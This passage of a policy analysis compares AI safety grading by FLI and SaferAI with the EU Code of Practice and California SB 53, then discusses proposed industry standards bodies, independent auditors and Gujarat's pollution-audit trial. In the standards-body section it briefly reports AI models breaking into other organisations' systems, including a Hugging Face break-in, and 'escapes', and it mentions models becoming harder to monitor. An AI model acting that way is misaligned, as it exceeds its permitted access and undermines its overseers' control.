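| Meta | C- | 4 | 21% | 3 |
| xAI | D | 5 | 16% | 5 |

The only difference in order is between Google DeepMind and Meta. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

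$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24}=0.9$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a developer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of developers. If FLI's letters are converted to grade points, the ordinary correlation that Berg and colleagues used is also about 0.9, well above the figure for any pair of ESG agencies.

Five cases are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval for $\rho$ runs from about 0.1 to 0.99, and the standard approximation used to calculate it is unreliable for so small a sample. The result also depends on two gaps of a single percentage point in SaferAI's scores. $\rho$ would be 0.8 if OpenAI had finished just ahead of Anthropic, and 1 if Google DeepMind had finished just ahead of Meta.

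The agreement between FLI and SaferAI may have little to do with frameworks, because the same few companies tend to lead whatever is being graded. Stanford's 2025 transparency index scores how much companies disclose in general, including about the water used in training. Its ranking also correlates at 0.9 with FLI's overall ranking for the five developers in FLI's index that Stanford has scored since at least 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral).

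Shared criteria inflate the agreement further. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took its four framework indicators from SaferAI. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own assessment, but FLI's reviewers did the scoring. The shared indicators remove most differences in scope before anyone gives a grade. The shared evidence probably removes some differences in measurement too, because the reviewers start from facts that SaferAI selected. If SaferAI misread a passage, the mistake could affect both grades. Agreement is harder to reach for ESG agencies that choose their own criteria.

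FLI also grades four developers that have no framework. If SaferAI's ranking put all four in joint last place, $\rho$ would rise to 0.95, but the increase would show only that both organisations recognised the lack of a framework.

Different weights alone could explain why the scales disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, since giving risk treatment more weight puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on SaferAI's scores. The scales may also disagree because they measure safety practices differently. FLI's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its security to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and found Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve developers, and marked Google DeepMind down for hedged wording.

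The two organisations also read different texts. FLI's evidence included 2026 frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while SaferAI scored 2025 versions. Only OpenAI and apparently xAI had not changed their frameworks in between. FLI gives one letter grade for the whole domain, so outsiders can't tell which cause mattered most. If FLI published a grade for each of the four indicators, outsiders could attempt the kind of analysis Berg and colleagues did.

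SaferAI and FLI differ more on the level of the grades than on how they rank the companies. OpenAI got 33% from SaferAI and a C+ from FLI, but the companies that got 20% and 21% from SaferAI got a C and a C- from FLI. Nobody could derive a reliable conversion from these grades, so a regulator setting a pass mark would have to pick one scale.

Results differ more when one grader checks whether a provision exists and another judges how strong it is. METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve published frameworks, while SaferAI's median score for governance, which includes much of what METR counts as accountability, is 20%.

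### Three practices under four sets of rules

Laws do not produce grades, so they can't be correlated with indices. It is more useful to compare what each body expects of a developer, one practice at a time.

| | FLI | SaferAI | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses | Measurable thresholds for danger and for safeguards, based on a stated risk tolerance | Measurable tiers of dangerous ability, at least one not yet reached | A description of the developer's own thresholds |
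| Independent testing before release | Tests by outside experts, judged on their access and independence | A promise of outside evaluation, with evaluators free to report | Tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | A statement of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Serious incident reporting | Public commitments, and a record of informing governments and other companies | A promise to disclose incidents, as part of governance | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
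| Evidence available | Public documents, press reports and survey answers | The published framework | The full framework and model report, test samples, and more on demand | Published documents, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Result of failure | A lower grade | A lower score and a suggested improvement | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or limits on the model | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

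The penalties in the Code's column come from the AI Act because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, the Code itself creates no binding obligations. A signatory that departs from the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

#### Thresholds

xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

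SaferAI's method scores only the current text of a company's safety framework, so xAI can lose points for lacking specific thresholds but not for removing them after a model had crossed them. FLI's reviewers can consider that history, but their reason for calling xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" was that nobody at the company has clear authority to act on them.

SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, xAI would have had to explain the change within 30 days and still describe some thresholds, but it could have made them vague. The Code is stricter because it requires signatories to use measurable tiers. Since xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, the AI Office could ask xAI where its measurable tiers are, whatever the public version contains.

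#### Independent testing

Under the Code, independent evaluators must assess a model before release unless the developer has already shown that a similar model is safe or can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The developer must give them enough time, information and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so a developer could truthfully report that no outsider had tested its model and still comply.

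When FLI asked developers about outside testing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after staff had already been using the model widely. FLI criticises this timing because it left the period of internal use largely unassessed. The Code's deadline for the model report is the day of release, so tests that finish after internal use begins can still meet it.

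FLI's grading sheet records that Meta's outside tests were complete before broad internal use. Yet FLI's summary of the results describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests relate to internal use. OpenAI got a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+, which may well be fair, since OpenAI's tests are broader. But a regulator who asked only whether outside tests were complete before broad internal use would have put Meta first.

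The Commission can evaluate a model itself before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), while FLI and SaferAI would need an invitation from the developer.

#### Incidents

An index can grade a developer's reporting policy and the incidents that became public, but the Commission can ask about incidents that did not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which FLI publishes, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected, and how they have changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers would improve every index, but the Commission has not published any.

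The Commission, like FLI, has to take developers' reports on trust until its AI Office uses its powers of inspection. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Stuart Russell, who sits on FLI's panel, supports the letter.

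### Why FLI does not grade against the law

FLI's grading sheets list the relevant provisions of the Code, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 beside many of the indicators. FLI describes these provisions as a baseline for reference that "does not prescribe grading thresholds." Reviewers may take the law into account but make their own judgements.

One reason to keep the law out of the rubric is that the nine developers do not all have the same legal duties. A rubric based on SB 53 would also reward a company for setting undemanding thresholds and keeping to them. A legal rubric would also be of little use in FLI's existential safety domain.

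FLI also lacks the evidence to decide whether a company has complied, because much of the information the Code requires goes only to the AI Office. A finding of breach in an index could easily be wrong.

Readers can't tell whether an F from FLI means that a company has probably broken the law or only that it has done nothing beyond what the law requires. FLI could keep its grades and add a separate mark for whether public evidence shows that the company meets the legal minimum. Stelling and colleagues suggest something similar for SaferAI, noting that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and that future work could align the two.

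Governance would be a good place to start comparing the scales with the law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's rule that signatories must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report turns this rule into a detailed checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries, as SaferAI did for its criteria. Internal audit is a common way to provide assurance, so if the AI Office used the checklist, some of the zeros that SaferAI gave for internal audit could point to gaps in legal compliance.

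A grader assessing Anthropic might now read its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is older and better known, or its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025. The framework defines large-scale harm much as SB 53 does, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, two of the risks that the Code requires developers always to address. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no capability thresholds for either.

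SaferAI scored only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework, while FLI's reviewers had both documents. A regulator would probably look first at the compliance framework. If that is the document that counts under SB 53, Anthropic could weaken a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what California can enforce. The much-criticised changes to its promise to pause would then lower its standing with graders but have little legal effect, unless the compliance framework repeats the promise.

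### Do signatories of the Code get better grades?

If the Code and FLI's index measured the same thing, developers that signed the Code should have better grades. This table compares the European Commission's list of signatories with FLI's Summer 2026 results. The last column averages the grade points for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, the two domains closest to the Code's safety chapter.

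| Developer | Code of Practice | FLI rank | FLI overall score | Average of the two closest domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 1 | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | 2 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full (as Google) | 3 | 2.01 | 2.15 |
| Meta | Declined | 4 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Z.ai | Not listed | 5 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | 6 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
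| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | 7 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | 8 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | Signed in full | 9 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The five developers that signed the safety chapter average 1.59, and the other four average 0.89. But the signatories include both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring developer in the index. There are 20 possible pairs of one signatory and one non-signatory, and the signatory has the higher overall score in 13 of them. If signatures were assigned at random, signatories would score higher in at least 13 pairs 28% of the time.

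Even this weak link is slightly circular, because signing the Code is one of FLI's ten indicators for Information Sharing. If a reviewer weights all ten equally, signing adds at most 0.07 to an overall score, which is too little to change the conclusion.

#### Signing is not compliance

A company signs the Code by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office. It has reasons to sign that are unrelated to its safety practices. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). A company can also have political reasons not to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

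Signing also requires very little of some companies. The Code's safety chapter applies only to developers whose models pose a systemic risk, and the 21 companies that signed in full include several small European firms. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model. If Mistral had none when FLI graded it, signing did not commit it to anything on safety at that time.

FLI stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the AI Office could impose fines, so Mistral's grade is not evidence that enforcement has failed. The next editions will be a fairer test of enforcement.

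Refusing to sign also does not show that a company does less. Meta has published a safety framework and had outsiders test its Muse Spark model. It has more public evidence on both subjects than Mistral.

#### The index covers more than the law

xAI got an F in both Current Harms and Governance, which mostly cover other matters than the systemic risks in the Code's safety chapter. In the two domains closest to that chapter, xAI rises from seventh place to fifth. Signatories also do better overall in those domains, with the higher average in 15 of the 20 pairs and a tie in one more. Scope therefore explains much of xAI's low rank.

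Removing military contracts, existential safety and whistleblowing from the comparison does not help Mistral. It got an F in both of the closest domains and ties with DeepSeek for last place, while Meta stays fourth.

#### The regulator may have documents the public lacks

FLI found no published safety framework from Mistral and no public mention of outside tests before release. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it should have given the AI Office a full framework and a report describing any outside tests or explaining why there were none. If it has done so, its two Fs from FLI would be accurate grades for public disclosure but poor evidence about its practices. If it has such a model and has filed nothing, the Fs would be a warning of a possible breach.

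The public record fits both possibilities, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the Code or the index is the better guide to Mistral's safety. The comparison does show that customers should not treat signing the Code as a substitute for a good grade on the index, or assume that the index measures compliance.

### What each does better

An index can show differences between companies that all comply with the law. Anthropic and xAI might both satisfy the AI Office, and the AI Office would have no reason to say which had done more. FLI and SaferAI can also grade a company wherever it is based, whether or not it sells anything in Europe or California.

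An index can set a higher standard than a law does. The Code lists human uplift trials as one example of a testing method, so a developer can choose another. FLI made them a separate indicator, so a developer that runs none can lose marks. A legislature might hesitate to require these trials because they are slow and expensive, but an index can put some pressure on developers to run them.

Outside indices also change faster than government standards. FLI added two indicators between its last two editions, which were about seven months apart, while the Code took more than a year to go from publication to enforcement. But companies can't easily plan around criteria that change with each edition, and a rule that can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover needs to be more predictable than a letter grade.

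Regulators have much better access to evidence. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Those companies may notice a change in a model's behaviour long before it appears in a published test. Regulators can also act on what they find. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them, whereas Mistral received an F and has not published a framework.

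FLI and the Commission need different amounts of proof. FLI can give an F because it found nothing, and the worst result of a mistake is an undeserved bad grade. The Commission can't fine a company just because the public has seen no framework, but it can treat the F as a reason to ask for the document. If the AI Office then announced which signatories had filed a framework, while keeping the contents confidential, FLI could tell whether Mistral had no framework or had one it hadn't published.

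## The industry's own standards body and outside audits

The European Commission can demand documents from AI developers and inspect their models. The United States has no federal law that gives an agency the same powers. In 2026 the Trump administration considered a regulator that the industry would help run and the government would supervise. That plan stalled, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing a standards body of their own, without government supervision.

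The model for both plans is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation that the industry pays for, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

### From a federal regulator to a private body

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, but only if the developers agree. The leading frontier models were already going through this testing by May 2026, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). foxxelabs' *Major AI Companies Commit to Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Through CAISI Partnership* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as participants. Because NIST is not a regulator, CAISI can't stop a model's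 release even if it finds a danger.

In June an executive order added classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, NIST and others 60 days to design the tests and decide which models to cover, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also put the Treasury in charge of a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* questions that choice because departments with much of the government's cyber expertise, such as Defense and Homeland Security, got only consulting roles.

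Officials also intervened that summer without any fixed procedure. They imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at their request before releasing it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says both companies called the moves excessive. These interventions gave the developers a strong reason to want a regulator with written rules.

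Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, had already proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, independent directors would share the board with company representatives, and a federal agency could veto its decisions.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body that would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train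 for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, and Axios led its story, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), with that power.

Thirty days would be longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given outside testers at most.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. A White House official would say only that the administration was considering several proposals. In August, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that a draft order to create the regulator had stalled, citing two people who had seen the draft. Hess (2026) also wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the draft had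 stalled, but seems to have relied on the same reporting.

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile been meeting regularly since July, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of American reports. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in September, also citing unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead with the body without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

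| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | The administration's plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 17 July 2026, by unnamed sources | 24 September 2026, by unnamed sources |
| Government supervisor | A federal agency, such as the Commerce Department | The federal government | The SEC | None |
| Power over developers | Binding rules for members | Voluntary review at first, then a condition of release in the US | Undecided | Not yet announced |

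### What the Standards Authority would do

OpenAI has confirmed the talks and the idea of a body like FINRA. Unnamed sources gave the body's name and timetable and said it would have no government supervisor. Unnamed sources also said the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still looking for a chief executive in late September, and the planned launch period had not passed by early December.

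Stan lists three tasks for the Authority, taken from reports that followed the first story. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

The standards body may be able to help soonest with incident reporting. It was unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A private body could require its members to report every escape, including harmless ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models break into other organisations' systems, so the founders would have useful cases to share from the start.

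Common standards for testing would take longer, because developers don't agree on which tests show that a model is safe. Google's June plan suggests that, until there are common benchmarks, each developer would publish its own safety framework and an auditor would check whether the developer had followed it. This would turn existing promises into something like a standard. But a developer could still lower that standard by rewriting its framework, as several have done, so the Authority would also need a rule on when members may weaken their frameworks.

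FARO would admit any company that has built a frontier model, but it is unclear which companies would qualify. Google suggests that the threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations used in state laws could serve as the test until a capability-based standard replaces it. If only the three founders joined, the voluntary body would cover the companies that already lead the Future of Life Institute's index but would have no authority over xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which received failing grades.

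The reports also leave open who would run the tests. Some of the most important tests need classified information, for example about nuclear weapons or the cyberattacks that intelligence agencies worry about most. Hassabis wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories to help with these, and Google wanted FARO's staff to have security clearances. A private body can't grant clearances, so the Authority may have to leave such tests to CAISI and the security agencies. Unless it agrees with them on who tests what, a developer could face three sets of cyber-risk tests, from CAISI, the agencies named in the June order and the Authority.

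Three of the companies involved in an earlier industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would be involved again. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 to advance safety research, develop evaluations and share good practice, according to Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. Its founding aims do not include certifying or punishing anyone. The Forum also set up a safety research fund of just over $10 million, but testing on the scale Hassabis has in mind would cost far more. If a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, the fund would pay for ten engineers for one year.

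### The case for an industry body

That salary estimate comes from *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate, had proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April, before Google or Hassabis did. He argues that the people who build frontier models know best how to test them, and that Congress caps civil service pay below what those people earn. An industry body can match their salaries, and it can write rules faster than an agency, which normally has to publish a draft and wait for comments. Google makes the same case, writing that frontier AI moves "too fast for traditional bureaucracy."

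The main objection to the standards body is that large companies would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but says the dispute is over "who writes them." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

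Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere came last when SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks, but the economic argument does not depend on his motives. An expensive test takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of Google's. And antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to delay their products. Thomas proposes that Congress write an exception for safety work. Without one, the Authority's members could share test methods with fairly little legal risk, but a joint slowdown might lead to an antitrust case.

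Developers of open-weight models have a more specific worry, that a rule that sounds neutral could be impossible for them to meet. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model after release can change or withdraw the model, but a company that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. If the Authority required every member to be able to fix a dangerous model within a week, no developer of open models could comply. The difference in risk is real, so a stricter test before an open release may be justified. But such a test would also suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had been adopted for safety or for those companies' commercial benefit.

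Supporters of a FINRA-style body have answers to this. Hassabis would put representatives of open-source developers on the board, exempt models below the frontier, and open membership to anyone whose model meets the benchmarks. Thomas would have members elect the industry's governors, so that no company owned a seat, and give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. On a board split that way, industry governors who voted together would need two independents to win a vote. They often wouldn't vote together, because a rule that is expensive for one developer may be cheap for its rival.

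Thomas would also leave some decisions to the government supervisor alone. It would decide who has to join the industry body, because existing members would gain from setting the membership rules in their own favour. It would also set the rules for open-weight models and keep a register of those that had passed tests at public expense. If the industry body failed to write a requested rule, the supervisor could write it instead. Thomas regards that threat as the best way to stop the body from doing only the minimum.

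The Authority would have no supervisor, so it would lack these last protections. Its founders could voluntarily adopt an independent majority and elections, but they could also change the arrangement later. Their best defence is Thomas's argument for starting without a law, which is that a voluntary body can begin work now and become part of a proper legal system later. But Thomas wanted even this early version to submit its guidelines to CAISI for approval.

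People also disagree about which harms the body should cover. Google proposes a special regulator for national security risks at the frontier, and mostly existing law for chatbots, jobs and other everyday uses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The division is defensible, since a test for weapons knowledge has little in common with a rule on chatbots for children. But a company could then pass all the Authority's tests and still do badly on the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain, where Meta did badly.

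### The case for public authority

In September a group of organisations took the opposite view in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). They called for standards set by "the government, not AI companies." The signatories argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether developers keep their own safety commitments. They want standards and independent audits to be mandatory, and states to remain free to go further than Congress.

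The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which both publish comparisons of developers, signed the letter, so they evidently do not think bad grades are enough. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Stan reports.

Even the developers accept part of this argument. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company had already urged Congress, in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differ from the letter's signatories mainly in wanting a single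 national system rather than separate state laws. The difference matters because a weak federal law that overrode California's could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

Critics of government control can cite the administration's conduct in the summer of 2026. In its August plan for federal oversight, ARI (2026) complains that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria." The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has also made it easier for a president to control such decisions because, Thomas writes, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A regulator might then favour a developer on good terms with the White House, or change its standards after every election. The president would have no such power over the board of a private body.

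Supporters of public authority can answer that if the criteria are unspecified, a law should specify them. A statute can publish the tests, require reasons for each decision and let a developer appeal to a court. It can also bind a company that would never volunteer, which even an independent private board cannot do. Expertise is the harder problem, and the EU unit that enforces the AI Act is small. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency high salaries and industry funding but says that it never has. That record reflects Congress's past choices, which it could change through the three frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026.

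### The case for independent auditors

A third group would rather change who does the checking. Independent auditors could check developers against either the Authority's standards or the law, so they would be useful whichever set of rules prevails. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, compares AI with cars, toys and medicines, whose makers can't simply certify their own products. Its paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the developer or a contractor it has chosen. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but both depend on the developer's cooperation.

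An auditor who depends on a client for future work may be too lenient with that client. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks and companies that paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose an auditor earns a fee of $F$ a year and expects to keep the client for $N$ years if the report is kind. If it overlooks a serious problem, there is a chance $p$ that the problem comes out and costs the auditor $L$ in lost business and lawsuits. A purely selfish auditor will be lenient when

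$$NF > pL$$

If an auditor charges $2 million a year, expects ten years of work and has a 5% chance of being exposed for leniency, it profits from being lenient unless exposure would cost it more than $400 million. Few small testing firms have that much to lose. Most auditors care about more than money, but a system that relies on this will gradually favour those most motivated by money, because developers can choose their auditors.

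The usual remedy is to let somebody else pick the auditor, which researchers have tested with pollution auditors in India. Nguyen and colleagues would go further. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but no money from an AI company would go to the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. The Authority would fail this condition if its founders paid for its standards, which is the obvious way to fund it.

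### Who hires the auditor and what the auditor sees

Google's June plan is the least demanding of the audit proposals. Each developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would get a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would then go to FARO in confidence. Google says these limits protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings. Once FARO has standards for the models themselves, auditors would test the models against them.

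Norvane, the invented developer with the four-day test, would probably pass the first kind of audit. It promises tests in its framework but doesn't say how long they should last, and it reports the results truthfully in its system card. An auditor who read only these documents would find that Norvane had kept its promises. The auditor would need to see the testers' logs or interview one of them privately to discover how little they did.

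*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to describe such differences. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, and level 4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels need methods that do not yet exist, such as ways to verify what a company's computers are doing without exposing its secrets.

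An assurance level is a grade for the audit, not the developer. It indicates how much confidence a result deserves. Norvane could pass an audit at level 1 and fail one at level 3. The levels help anyone comparing companies, because two clean reports may rest on very different evidence. The scale can be used whether a developer, a government or a private body chooses and pays the auditor. If the findings have to stay confidential, a developer could still publish the level of its audit, so that readers of an index would at least know whether the auditor had seen more than they had.

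FAS focuses on auditors' independence. It wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system. Auditors would no longer risk losing their next job by writing a strict report, because developers would not choose their auditors. FAS prefers private auditors under federal supervision to a new agency that tests models itself, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of agencies.

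The weak point is that participation is voluntary. If auditors became too strict for the industry, companies could leave together and stop paying fees, so the pressure that assignment removes from each auditor could return to the clearinghouse as a whole. Audits also depend on developers giving the assigned auditor access. The clearinghouse could address both problems by setting a minimum level of access and requiring a public summary of every audit, but it would then need to offer developers something in return. Thomas suggests buying AI only from companies that comply with approved standards. Protecting developers from some lawsuits is another option, but a riskier one, because people harmed by a badly audited model might then have nobody to sue.

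Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that the small American exchange had proposed annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. Of the four proposals, this one puts the most emphasis on informing the public. If it works like an ordinary financial audit, the company will choose and pay the examiner, which creates a conflict of interest. The examiner's access will matter as much as it does for Norvane, because a company may not follow a policy that looks excellent on paper.

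American stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations under the SEC, so this plan has a government supervisor, which the Standards Authority lacks. But its reach is much narrower, because an exchange can set conditions only for companies that list their shares on it, and a developer that dislikes those conditions can list elsewhere. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, though both were considering going public within a year. The standards could still influence them if big investors came to expect such an examination, or if a larger exchange copied it.

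### Voluntary promises of outside testing

In the meantime, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

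A commitment to outside audits "where appropriate" adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which already requires independent evaluators before release, with two defined exceptions. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company define its own exceptions. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Code, so even the three companies planning the Authority have not all committed to it.

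The nonbinding accord with the White House is more specific, because it gives developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. No federal clearinghouse will exist by then, and the Standards Authority may not exist yet either, so each company will probably have to decide for itself which auditors are competent and independent.

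## What ratings and audits achieved in other industries

Nobody has run a controlled test of whether grades or audits make AI developers safer, so the best evidence comes from other industries. The strongest comes from a randomised trial of audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence on public grades for restaurants, surgeons and cars is weaker, because researchers had to compare places or products that also differed in other ways.

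### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. No audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

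In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years they assigned each of these plants a random auditor, paid from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover real measurements. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

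Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent checkers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% of them as just below it. The checkers found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal. Under the new system the rate was about 5%, roughly 80% lower.

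Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not hired it. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if a few extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

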